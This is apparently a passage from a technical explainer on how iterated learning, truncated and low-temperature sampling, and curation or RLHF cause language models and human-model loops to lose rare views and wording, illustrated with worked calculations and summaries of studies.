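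The same thing happens to variation in language, even when each person changes it very little. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, studied people who learned words that were inconsistently paired with new objects. As Morgan and Levy (2016) summarise the finding, people who had learned two labels for one object used the more frequent label slightly more often than they had heard it. This small effect compounded along a chain of learners. As an invented example, if each learner cut the less common label's share by a tenth, a label that started at 30 percent would fall to 27 percent after one learner, which is hard to notice, and to about 10 percent after ten.

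Smith and Wonnacott found a similar contrast in 2010, using an artificial language with two plural markers that varied unpredictably. People who learned it on their own largely preserved the unpredictability, but it gradually disappeared along chains of learners. Both markers could still survive if each became attached to particular nouns. A rare moral view might survive in a comparable way, for example if a model mentioned it only when a question named the religious group that holds it. Most people who asked the same moral question would then never see that view.

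When people pass on speech, the listener's expectations can also change it. Meylan and colleagues ran a large online game of Telephone, in which each participant repeated a sentence that the previous one had recorded. Statistical models that accounted for sentence structure predicted the changes best, which suggests that listeners drew on their knowledge of what people are likely to say. Each new listener could therefore replace an odd sentence with a more likely one.

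Drift can also eliminate variation in a chain when each learner hears only a few examples, so a chain that ends with a single word doesn't prove that anyone preferred it. Changes that consistently go the same way are stronger evidence, such as 28 out of 32 chains reaching the same rule, or learners exaggerating the majority form on average.

### A person and a model take turns

A person who passes on a model's output therefore brings a second set of habits to the loop. To see what happens when the two sets differ, suppose a model and a person take turns. Each keeps what it received with probability 1 − b and otherwise draws from its own prior, so b measures how strongly a learner's own habits affect the result. It is near 0 for someone who reposts a chatbot's answer almost unchanged and near 1 for someone who writes from her own convictions.

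If the human prior gives the rarest view 2 percent, the model's prior gives it nothing, and b is 0.2 for both, the view's share settles at 1.1 percent after the human step. The model then keeps four fifths of this, about 0.9 percent. The person keeps four fifths of that, about 0.7 percent, and adds a fifth of her own 2 percent, or 0.4 points, which brings the share back to 1.1 percent. A view that starts at 2 percent is already down to about 1.2 percent within five full turns.

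If b is H for the person and M for the model, the share after the human step is 2 percent times H / (H + M − HM). The table gives a few cases.

| Person's b | Model's b | Share after the human step | Share after the model's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

In a loop without people, the view would fall to zero in all four cases. With people, it survives, but its share depends on how strong their habits are relative to the model's. The last row is discouraging because it probably resembles a lot of ordinary editing. The model's habits are no stronger there than in the first row, but the person changes so little that the view loses almost four fifths of its share.

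People can also be the ones who remove a view, as they would if the model's prior gave it a 2 percent probability and the human prior gave it zero. This could happen to a view that is hard to restate, or to an irregular word that a model has memorised from old books. The human step therefore does not always restore diversity.

Real populations contain more than two kinds of learner, and their priors don't all count equally. Suppose that in a chain with learners in random order, nine in ten are people with a b of 0.05 and one in ten is a model with a b of 0.8. The model takes a tenth of the turns but accounts for 64 percent of the long-run result. The view settles at about 0.7 percent, compared with 1.8 percent if each learner's prior had equal weight. Navarro and colleagues reported in 2018, based on simulations and an experiment, that learners with the most extreme biases often distort chains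 this way, so the outcome may match neither the group's average nor any individual in it.

Stubbornness can also protect a rare view. Suppose 2 percent of people always argue for the rarest view, whatever they have just read, while the other 98 percent never come up with it but pass it on four out of five times that they receive it. The view's share settles at about 9 percent, more than four times the share of people committed to it. People with unusual moral convictions often hold them firmly, so this may be the most realistic way for the human step to preserve rare views.

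The exact percentages depend on everyone learning from a single predecessor. Nearly everyone learns from several people, and Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, found that this makes the link between prior and outcome less direct. The calculations are best used to tell which side gains when one learner's habits become stronger.

### The need to be understood

So far, no one in these chains has had to understand anyone else. The easiest language to learn has one word for everything, and in 2015 Simon Kirby and three co-authors showed that languages passed along without any need to communicate tend to degenerate in roughly this way. When people also have to use the language to tell each other things, it becomes compositional, meaning that speakers build messages from reusable parts, as "red" and "car" combine in "red car".

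*AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission* (2024), a letter to *Nature* by Kenny Smith, Kirby and two colleagues, applied the idea to generative models. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the letter as arguing that a need to be expressive could stop models from settling on a few bland sentences and from producing rare gibberish. If so, people would help simply by using a model's output for something and rejecting what doesn't work.

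Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested how human and machine habits combine when the goal is to communicate. Players learned made-up words, such as "watopo", for pictures that differed in shape, colour and number. One player then named a picture, and the other had to pick it out from four. Fifteen pairs were two people, and in another fifteen a person played with the language model Llama 3 70B, believing it was human. The researchers compared them with pairs of models. All three kinds of pair developed vocabularies that worked. The model pairs' languages had less variation and were more likely to have the same word for different pictures. The mixed pairs' languages were closer to those of the human pairs.

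This outcome is better than simple averaging would predict, and it suggests that a person who needs an answer from a model can bring its language closer to human usage. But the experiment was small, and the model always gave its most probable word, which would reduce variation regardless of what it had learned. The players also found out about every misunderstanding immediately, whereas someone who publishes a chatbot's essay rarely finds out what readers took it to mean.

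Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran a larger test without people. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, an unreplicated preprint, they trained two language models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on the models' own output for ten generations of 50,000 passages each. Every generation started from the same original model, so each learner had the same prior, as in the theorem. Of the 50 types of sentence construction they tracked, the rarest quarter ended with 32 percent of its original variety, as measured by entropy, and the most common quarter with 88 percent. Constructions such as rhetorical questions lasted about four generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted almost nine. Irregular English verb forms fell by 43 percent. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" remained.

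Five repeated runs became more alike over time, as they should under a shared bias, whereas drift would have driven them apart. However, the researchers generated the text with settings that favoured probable words and discarded the least probable ones, which also pushes every run in the same direction. The results therefore can't show how much of the loss came from the learner.

Guo and colleagues also tested a stand-in for the need to be understood. A separate model scored each passage, for example on whether that model could answer questions about the content, and only the top 70 percent went into the next round. The variety of constructions ended at 4.3 bits with this filter, compared with 3.1 bits with no filter and 3.2 bits when 30 percent of passages were discarded at random. The filter weakened the learner's bias without removing it. Language still became more regular, but much more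 slowly, with irregular verb forms falling by 15 percent instead of 43.

These results fit the theory very neatly, but there are reasons to be careful with them. The preprint wrongly credits the *Nature* letter to Shumailov and colleagues, whose work the letter was responding to. It also treats a slower decline in frequency from common to rare words as a sign of narrowing, when it ordinarily means that word frequencies have become more even. Neither problem invalidates the main measurements, but both make independent replication more important. The filter also relied on a model's judgement of whether a passage made sense, and human readers may judge differently.

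Even if speakers always had to make themselves understood, this would protect only the distinctions in the tail that listeners use. If a chatbot described the 2 percent view in words that readers took for the 8 percent view, someone who held the rarer view would have a reason to object. But a chatbot could state the majority view clearly a thousand times, and be understood each time, without ever mentioning the rarest view. The need to be understood also doesn't protect alternative phrasings that mean the same thing. Scientists once mostly wrote "Roentgenogram", and as Vanmassenhove recounts, the shorter "X-ray" replaced it without any influence from language models.

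### Habits that people and models share

Learner bias persists when people are part of the loop, but it changes because people add their own biases to the model's. Whether this helps rare outcomes survive depends on how much the two sets of biases differ. They probably overlap somewhat, since models learn mostly from human writing.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, looked for this effect by running chains on GPT-4, in which they used each answer to generate the data for the next question without retraining the model. In one task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads. That estimate determined the next ten flips. Over 12 rounds, most of the 100 chains moved towards estimates that the coin would nearly always land the same way, much as people's chains do. GPT-4's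 expectations about causes and everyday quantities, such as lifespans, also resembled those of people.

The coin result is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only ten flips per round, drift alone would have driven many chains towards the extremes even if GPT-4 had reported exactly the share it saw. The researchers also had to compare many of the human and machine results by eye from published graphs. Still, the overlap across several tasks is a reason not to assume that people will correct a model's habits. If irregular verbs or complicated moral positions are hard for both people and models to retain, each round removes a little more of them. People are more likely to restore a view when their reason for holding it, such as their upbringing or experience, doesn't depend on how easy it is to learn.

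## Loss when the model generates: truncated and sharpened sampling

Even a model that had learned the four views perfectly might not give them in the right proportions, because of its decoding method. This is the rule that turns the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of a word) into text. Most common methods pick probable tokens more often than those probabilities imply.

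Top-k and nucleus sampling, as described earlier, discard the least probable options. Temperature discards nothing but changes the odds. If the model gives option i a probability of p_i, sampling at temperature T gives it a probability of

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / (p_1^(1/T) + p_2^(1/T) + … + p_n^(1/T)).

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the more probable tokens, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, as in greedy decoding. Beam search keeps several unfinished passages, extends each, and retains those with the highest total probability. Greedy decoding and ordinary beam search use no randomness, so the same prompt produces the same text every time.

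Developers have a good reason to avoid the tail of a model's distribution. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, found that text drawn directly from a model's probabilities was incoherent and almost unrelated to the context, while beam search produced repetitive text. The tail contains the model's mistakes as well as rare views, and a cut-off based on probability removes both.

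### A single cut or a compounding loss

Suppose each of the four views is a single option, and each new model trains on an unlimited number of answers from the previous one and exactly reproduces each view's share of them. This rules out drift and learner bias, so any loss comes from decoding.

| Decoding method | 60% view | 30% view | 8% view | 2% view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus 0.95, after one round | 61.2% | 30.6% | 8.2% | 0 |
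| Nucleus 0.95, after five rounds | 61.2% | 30.6% | 8.2% | 0 |
| Temperature 0.8, after one round | 66.0% | 27.7% | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Temperature 0.8, after five rounds | 89.1% | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.003% |

Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 95 percent removes the rarest view in the first round and changes nothing after that. It discards the least common remaining view only if that view's share is 5 percent or less, and the third view has 8 percent. With a threshold of 91 percent, the first round would again remove the rarest view, and rescaling would raise the combined share of the top two from 90 to 91.8 percent. The second round would then remove the third view, because the top two alone would exceed the threshold.

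Sampling at a temperature below 1 never removes a view completely, but its effect compounds with each round. The most common view starts out 30 times as common as the rarest. At a temperature of 0.8, that ratio grows to 70 after one round and to about 32,000 after five. Dohmatob and colleagues call the effect of truncation "tail cutting" and the effect of low temperature "tail narrowing".

Drift can make a cut-off more destructive. Suppose the loop has settled on three views under nucleus sampling, one of them with an 8 percent share, but each new model learns from only 100 answers. The 8 percent view has about a 17 percent chance of making up 5 percent or less of the next sample, and the next cut would then remove it. Without the cut-off, the view would disappear only if it were missing from the sample entirely, which has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening in one round.

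Real samplers cut individual tokens, though, and a view takes many tokens to express. If the model has to choose the rarest view at a single word, such as "yes" or "no", nucleus sampling will delete it. But if the model reaches that view through two successive choices, each with a probability of 14 percent, both choices survive the cut even though the view's total probability is still about 2 percent. Truncation therefore removes rare wording more reliably than rare opinions.

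### Why low temperature leaves one survivor

Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) proved in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* that this narrowing continues even if developers keep all the original data. In their model, a generator learns from a fixed set of real examples, adds its own output to the set, and retrains. If the generator accurately reproduces how often each example appears in its data and always samples at a temperature below 1, then for almost every starting point the probability of every output but one approaches zero. At temperatures above 1, the surviving outputs become equally common, so the original proportions are still lost.

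The proof compares the model's new output with the existing data. At any temperature below 1, the leading option makes up a larger share of the new output than of the existing data, so adding the output raises that option's share. Its advantage is then even greater in the next batch. A temperature of 0.99 leads to the same result as 0.5, but more slowly.

Accumulation slows the process considerably. By their equation, if the four-view loop runs at a temperature of 0.8, the pool has to grow to about 3.3 times its original size before the rarest view falls from 2 to 1 percent of it. If each round's answers replaced the pool instead, that view would fall below 1 percent in one round. Keeping old data only postpones the damage from low temperature, although it permanently limits the damage from drift.

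At a temperature of exactly 1, the original distribution need not disappear. Marchi and colleagues show that its shares move only a limited distance if the learner's errors have no consistent direction, and that they move less when the original dataset is larger. They doubt that the public web meets these conditions, since every model contributing to it would have to sample without adjusting its output distribution. The theorem still applies if a limited amount of outside data arrives in each round, although enough outside data can prevent the collapse.

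### The OPT-125M experiment

The best-known evidence of collapse in a language model comes from an experiment whose decoding method already favoured common text. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured the results by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when predicting real text. Lower is better, and fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34.

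When later models trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, each round included a random 10 percent of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. The models in that version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference. In both versions, later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some strange text that the first model would never have produced.

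Shumailov and colleagues generated all the continuations in their language experiment with five-way beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing at random from the model, so it would discard rare continuations even if the model were perfect and the dataset unlimited. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate finite sampling, which they consider the primary cause of collapse. Their mathematical argument about drift doesn't depend on this experiment.

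They checked whether repeated phrases, a common fault of generated text, were responsible. Penalising repetition made later models worse, doubling their perplexity compared with the original experiment. But this test kept the same preference for probable text and only made the model avoid words it had already used.

### Experiments that vary the decoding

*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) tested six decoding methods in a similar loop. Two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, continued passages from Wikipedia over nine rounds. The table shows the paper's diversity score, which falls when a text repeats short phrases. Human text scored 88.8.

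| Decoding method | GPT-2, start | GPT-2, after nine rounds | SmolLM2, start | SmolLM2, after nine rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 94.9 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 91.6 |
| Nucleus 0.95 | 92.3 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 47.4 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 84.6 | 70.2 | 82.6 | 57.4 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 87.8 | 25.1 | 83.0 | 24.4 |
| Five-way beam search | 16.8 | 10.9 | 6.8 | 2.9 |

Beam search had removed most of the diversity before any model trained on generated text, which supports the criticism of the OPT-125M experiment. Greedy decoding did similar damage. The low temperature did less harm than beam search at the start but much more over the following rounds, as expected if the loss compounds. Nucleus sampling kept removing diversity after the first cut, at least in SmolLM2. A passage contains hundreds of choices, and each new model changes which options fall below the cut-off.

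GPT-2's output in the first row's loop ended up almost nothing like human writing. Its similarity to human text fell from 90 to 7 on a 100-point scale, while SmolLM2's fell only from 91 to 84. Text can score well on diversity because it is full of nonsense, so the first row is not enough reason for developers to sample at a temperature of 1.

A count of distinct words comes closer to measuring the tail. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds, varied only the decoding, and then measured every model with the same sampler. With no cut-off and a temperature of 1, the number of distinct words fell by 43 percent. It fell by 87 percent at a temperature of 0.9, and by 95 percent at a temperature of 0.7 or a nucleus setting of 0.8. In each of ten combinations of model, language and training method, nucleus sampling at 0.8 removed more distinct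 words or characters than sampling without a cut-off.

The 43 percent figure shows that much of the loss remained when decoding did nothing to favour common words. Drift and learner bias are the obvious candidates to explain it. However, the size of the loss depends on how much text is examined, and it was only 24 percent in the first 13,000 words. The study is a single-author preprint, and its code was not yet public when it appeared.

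Overall diversity increased in the same loop. The chance that two random words would match almost halved, mainly because very common words made up less of the text. "The" fell from 4.9 to 1.8 percent of all words. A developer who tracked only this measure would have concluded that the model's language was becoming richer and missed the loss of rare words.

A software setting can also cause a rapid loss of diversity that looks like collapse. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that vLLM, a program for running language models, can give every request in a batch the same random draws. If researchers also reuse the same seed (the number that determines those draws), every round repeats them. Training then reinforces whichever phrases the draws happened to favour, and the next round favours them again. In one model, the share of distinct four-word phrases fell from 98 to 15 percent in three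 rounds. When each request had its own seed, the share stayed near its starting value, even though the sampler still used a nucleus setting of 0.95.

This is an extreme version of the bottleneck described earlier, in which 1,000 posts repeat 20 chatbot answers. Liu and Han found signs of the problem in the released data of a peer-reviewed study of model collapse, so some published rates of collapse may be too high. Their result is less reassuring about truncation, because the number of distinct phrases can stay high while rare words disappear.

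### What people can put back

People who select or rate a model's answers can't restore those that truncated sampling removes, because they can't pick or reward an answer the model never gives. Srivastava shows that if a sampler keeps k options, no reweighting of them can raise diversity above that of k equally likely options. The same limit applies to people choosing between the options, so with three views left, they can at best make all three equally common. Training on ratings also narrows a model's output for separate reasons.

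Low temperature leaves selectors and raters slightly more variety than truncation does. At a temperature of 0.8, the rarest view has about a 4 percent chance of appearing among four answers, roughly half its chance at 1.

Users can't always solve the problem by changing the sampling settings. According to OpenRouter, a service that provides access to models from many companies, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k setting users send, so the developer decides how the model samples.

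People who draw on knowledge from outside the model can restore what the sampler removed. Suppose half the answers in each new training set are written by people and half come from a model that uses nucleus sampling at 0.95. If the rarest view appears in 2 percent of the people's answers and none of the model's, it makes up 1 percent of the training set. The same happens in every later round, so the view stays at 1 percent.

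However, the view is still missing from the model's answers. The next model learns to give it a probability of 1 percent, and the cut-off removes it again. The table compares the rarest view's long-run share of the training data with its share of the model's output.

| Fresh human answers in each round | Nucleus 0.95: training data | Nucleus 0.95: output | Temperature 0.8: training data | Temperature 0.8: output |
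|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 0 | 1.9% | 0.9% |

Under nucleus sampling, more human writing raises the view's share in the data but never brings it back into the answers. A developer who removed the cut-off would find the view still in the model, but people who learn about the question only from the chatbot will never see it. New writing that includes the view therefore has to come from people who know it from elsewhere and still bother to write it down. Andrew Peterson's model of truncated AI sources deals with what happens when the chatbot becomes easier to consult than those other sources.

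With even a small amount of real data, a model can eventually learn what truncated text leaves out. In Dohmatob and colleagues' simplified model of learning, progress stalls once the learner has absorbed everything in the truncated text, then resumes when it has seen enough real examples. The length of the stall is inversely proportional to the share of real data, so a tenth of the share makes the stall ten times as long. This result applies most clearly to questions with one correct answer, so it is more relevant to obscure facts than to moral questions on which people disagree.

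Human writers naturally use some rare wording. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) checked whether five open models could have produced each token of human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles under common sampling settings. Nucleus sampling would have excluded about 4 percent of the tokens at 0.95 and about 8 percent at 0.9. Top-k sampling would have excluded 8 percent with k = 50 and 18 percent with k = 10. The excluded tokens were disproportionately content words rather than function words like "of" and "the".

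If each token had an independent 4 percent chance of being excluded, a sentence of 20 tokens would have only a 45 percent chance of containing no excluded token. The exclusions probably aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. In the same study, samplers that keep every token above a minimum probability, however many there are, excluded 4 to 5 percent of human tokens, compared with almost 9 percent for similarly strict nucleus sampling at 0.9. A better cut-off can therefore recover some of the tail without any help from people.

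An editor restores rare wording only where she writes new text. If a press officer replaces one sentence in ten of a drafted announcement, the other nine still contain only wording the sampler could produce. Correcting the grammar of all ten would restore even less. She also won't add a rare view unless she knows it and thinks it belongs there, and a fluent draft gives her little reason to look for what is missing.

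### Variety from the prompts

People also affect the output before the model writes anything, because they ask different questions. With greedy decoding, which involves no chance, 1,000 people get the same answer if they all type the same words, but their answers can differ if their prompts do.

Srivastava expresses this as C = W − V. C is the chance that two tokens match when each may come from any prompt, and W is the average chance that two tokens drawn for the same prompt match. V measures how much the model's probabilities vary between prompts. He tested this on a small chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 200 passages from four books. At a temperature of 0.1, W was 0.90, so the model nearly always continued a given passage with the same token. But V was 0.88, which left C at only about 0.02, so the tokens still varied widely overall, and nearly all of that variety came from the passages.

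Different passages from novels naturally have different next words, but the test doesn't show that rewording a question brings out a different moral view. To do that, the prompt has to contain something that changes which view is most probable. Suppose 2 percent of users mention that they belong to a community where the rarest view is standard, and the model therefore treats it as the most likely answer for them. Even greedy decoding will then give them that view, and if they post the answers, it returns to the training data at its full 2 percent share.

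Most people who ask a moral question probably don't describe their background first. If 1,000 users only reword the question, each version may still have the same most probable answer, and the cut-off works as before. Personal details in a prompt can preserve a rare view, but users have to know enough to include them. Someone who has never heard of the 2 percent view, and asks the chatbot which views exist, is unlikely to write a prompt that brings it up.

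## Loss through preference: raters, curators and reward models

Raters remove an answer because they like another one better, however often the model would have produced it, whereas a sampling cut-off removes answers because they are improbable. Unlike drift, learner bias and truncated sampling, this mechanism needs people, or at least a model of what people prefer, because otherwise training would have no reward to increase.

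People's preferences reach a model in two ways. In curation, people pick among a model's outputs, and the next model trains on their picks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer uses people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. The developer then trains the generator to score well on the reward model. Both procedures change the odds between answers in nearly the same way.

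### Ten rounds of picking

Ferbach and colleagues describe curation as a user choosing one of K outputs. The chance that the user picks output x is e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r over all K outputs, where r is the reward. A user choosing between two outputs whose rewards differ by 0.2 picks the one with the higher reward about 55 percent of the time. Many people wouldn't notice that they had such a weak preference.

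The next model trains only on the picks. If each user chooses among a very large number of outputs, the new share of output x is

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the outputs of round t).

The denominator is the same for every output, so each round multiplies the odds of one output relative to another by e raised to the difference in their rewards. If an output's reward is 0.2 lower than another's, its relative odds fall to 82 percent of their initial value after one round and to e^(−0.2 × 10), or 13.5 percent, after ten.

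The table applies this to the four-view question, when one view's reward is 0.2 above or below that of the other three.

| Reward | 60% view after ten rounds | 30% view | 8% view | 2% view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% view scores lower | 61.1% | 30.5% | 8.1% | 0.3% |
| 60% view scores higher | 91.7% | 6.2% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 60% view scores lower | 16.9% | 62.3% | 16.6% | 4.2% |
| 2% view scores higher | 53.2% | 26.6% | 7.1% | 13.1% |

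How much of its share a view loses depends on its reward, not on how rare it is. In the second row, the three less common views each keep about a fifth of their share, whether they started at 30 percent or 2 percent. In the third row, the most common view loses most of its share and the rarest view doubles its share. If raters liked the rarest view best, as in the last row, it would overtake all the others within about 20 rounds.

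Real users choose among far fewer outputs, which slows the process. With four candidates, as on Midjourney, the less-liked output's odds fall to about 22 percent of their starting value after ten rounds, and with two candidates to about 35 percent. Ferbach and colleagues also show that no output's share can grow more than K-fold in one round, where K is the number of candidates, so a small K limits how fast any output can become dominant.

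It doesn't change where the loop ends up, though. They prove that the loop converges on the outputs with the highest reward among those the first model could produce, and that all others disappear. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their relative proportions. If the 60 percent view and the 2 percent view tied, the loop would end with about 97 percent of the first and 3 percent of the second, and the other two views would disappear. The proof assumes that each new model reproduces the picks exactly, so it excludes drift and learner bias.

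An experiment in the same paper shows how a view could become rarer without anyone disliking it. The researchers trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and used an image classifier in place of a human curator. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator produced almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds, as expected. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever category it chose. This reward was not designed to favour any category, but the categories' shares of the images still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others.

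Something similar could happen with text. If a model's training data contains little about the 2 percent view and the model explains it clumsily, raters who care only about clarity will pick those explanations less often, and may help remove the view without realizing it.

### Adding real data to the picks

Fresh human data prevents complete loss here too. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, derive the balance for a loop with very many candidates. If a fraction f of each training set is fresh, the share of output x settles at

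p(x) = p_human(x) × f / (1 − (1 − f) × e^r(x) / c),

where p_human is the output's share in the fresh data and c is the average of e^r once the loop has settled. Suppose the 2 percent view scores 0.2 lower than the rest. With 10 percent fresh data it settles at about 0.8 percent, and with 50 percent at about 1.7 percent.

The guarantees are weaker for a realistic number of candidates. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop settles if the fraction of fresh data exceeds (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of outputs users choose among. With four outputs, that is three quarters. Ferbach and colleagues need the same condition for their bound on how far the model can move from the real data. Below that threshold the loop may still be stable, but nobody has proved it in general. In a CIFAR-10 run with two thirds real images and one third curated ones, the ten categories stayed roughly equal in size,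 while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

### The same change in a single update

In RLHF, the developer looks for the model π that maximises

(average reward under π) − β × (distance of π from π_ref).

The reference model, π_ref, is the generator before this stage, usually after ordinary training on good example answers. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π / π_ref) over the new model's answers. It penalises the new model for favouring answers that the reference model would rarely give. The number β sets the size of the penalty.

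At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That requires r − β × log(π / π_ref) to have the same value for every answer, and rearranging gives

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β).

A reward gap of 0.2 therefore multiplies the odds by e^(−0.2/β). At β = 0.1 this is e^(−2), the same 13.5 percent as after ten rounds of curation. Ferbach and colleagues show that, in general, t rounds of curated retraining with very many candidates give the same distribution as one round of RLHF with β = 1/t. They find this surprising because the people who train on the picks never see a reward or a rejected output.

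The two routes can also compound. Suppose a model goes through RLHF at β = 0.1, and its answers become the reference for the next model, which goes through the same stage. A view that scores 0.2 lower keeps 13.5 percent of its odds after the first model and 1.8 percent after the second. The 2 percent view would then fall to 0.04 percent. This can happen because the KL penalty only keeps each model close to its predecessor, not to the original population.

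These formulas describe the optimum, and actual training may stop well short of it. They are a better guide to the direction and relative size of the losses than to the exact shares in any commercial model.

### What raters contribute and what the algorithm contributes

If a model gives the majority view more often after RLHF than before, the raters may have favoured that view, or the training method may have exaggerated it. Better raters would help only in the first case.

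*Verbalized Sampling* (2025), a paper on the loss of variety after preference training, puts much of the blame on raters. People tend to like text that feels familiar, so between two equally good answers they lean towards the more typical one. The paper calls this typicality bias and reports finding it in existing human ratings, after allowing for the correctness of the answers. In its model, the reward is the answer's true quality plus w times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. Putting that into the formula for the optimum gives

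π ∝ π_ref^(1 + w/β) × e^(true quality/β).

If all four views are equally good, quality cancels out and only the exponent changes their shares. When w equals β, the model squares each view's share and rescales. The four views go from 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent to 78.8, 19.7, 1.4 and 0.09 percent, the same result as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. This is the only case in which a view loses share because it is rare, and it happens because the raters reward familiarity.

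Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, instead assume a reward model that represents human preferences perfectly. In the four-view question, e^r would then be proportional to 60, 30, 8 and 2. Suppose the reference model has also learned those shares correctly. At β = 1, the optimum is proportional to the product of the two, so the shares are squared and again come to 78.8, 19.7, 1.4 and 0.09 percent after normalization. This happens even though no rater is biased, because the training method counts the same information twice, once through the reference model and once through the reward. At β = 0.1, the reward counts ten times, and the most common view gets more than 99.9 percent.

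Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this, in which the model practically disregards minority preferences. The effect can also work against a majority. If the reference model gives one of two answers a probability of only 1 percent and nine out of ten people prefer that answer, the optimal model at β = 1 still gives it only about 8 percent. Replacing the KL penalty with related measures of distance doesn't solve the problem, because they all compare the new model with the same lopsided reference.

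Xiao and colleagues' evidence that this happens in practice is less direct. They drew random pairs of responses from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model usually gave one response a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences between them were much more even. They suggest length as a likely cause, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, which makes a long response nearly always much less probable than a short one. But thousands of different texts can express the same moral view, and the view's probability is the sum of theirs. Two responses can therefore differ enormously in probability even if the views they express are equally common in the model's output.

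It is also debatable whether the double counting is a fault. The developer of an arithmetic chatbot wants the best answer every time, not a model that gives wrong answers as often as people do. The optimum is biased only if the aim is to reproduce the proportions of people's preferences, which is not a stated aim of standard RLHF. That aim seems reasonable for contested moral questions, but the developer has to choose it and change the objective to match.

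Xiao and colleagues propose such a change, replacing the KL penalty with a term, −log π, that rewards the model for spreading its probability across responses. The optimum is then π ∝ e^r, which matches the preferences in the reward model and no longer depends on the reference model. Used alone, the new term led to nonsensical text, because the reference model had been keeping the language natural. So they applied it only to responses with a high enough probability under the reference model and kept a penalty for the others, which leaves very improbable responses at a disadvantage. In their tests, the gap between the model's preferences and the reward model's was smaller than with standard RLHF, by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B.

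However, matching the reward model more closely doesn't always increase variety. For Llama-2-7B at β = 0.1, the paper's entropy measure, which rises with output diversity, was between 0.82 and 0.90 with the new method and 0.92 with the standard one. The method also can't correct for skewed ratings. If the reward contains typicality bias, a model that matches the reward perfectly will reproduce the raters' preference for the familiar.

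In theory, both causes reduce diversity, and fixing one leaves the other in place. An organisation whose raters had no preference for familiar answers would still lose rare views because of the double counting in the objective. Even with the objective fixed, diversity could still suffer depending on who rated the answers.

### Thirty-eight writers and two models

The best experiment on how this affects people's own writing compared a model with preference training to one without. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 native English speakers with experience in writing or copy-editing. They wrote argumentative essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school.

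In each session, a writer wrote three essays on different topics in random order: one alone, one with GPT-3 (a base model), and one with InstructGPT (a model trained on human feedback). Each condition had ten essays per topic, for 300 essays in total. In the two assisted conditions, writers could press the tab key to see five possible continuations. They had to do this at least five times per essay, but they could reject every suggestion. Both models ran at a temperature of 0.9 with the same mild penalty on repeated words, so a difference between them can't be due to decoding settings.

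The researchers used another model to summarise each essay as a list of key points, about seven on average. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how much the wording of those points overlapped between essays on the same topic.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for suggestions per essay | none | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | none | 71% | 70% |
| Share of the text written by the model | none | 36% | 32% |
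| Similarity of key points between essays | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Unique key points, at one of four thresholds | 94% | 93% | 88% |

Writers relied on both models about equally, but only InstructGPT made their essays significantly more alike. Essays written with it were about 8 percent more similar than essays written alone, a modest effect that varied by topic. InstructGPT essays were the most similar on seven of the ten topics. The effect also appeared with a second measure of similarity, and InstructGPT essays had the lowest share of unique key points at every threshold the researchers tried.

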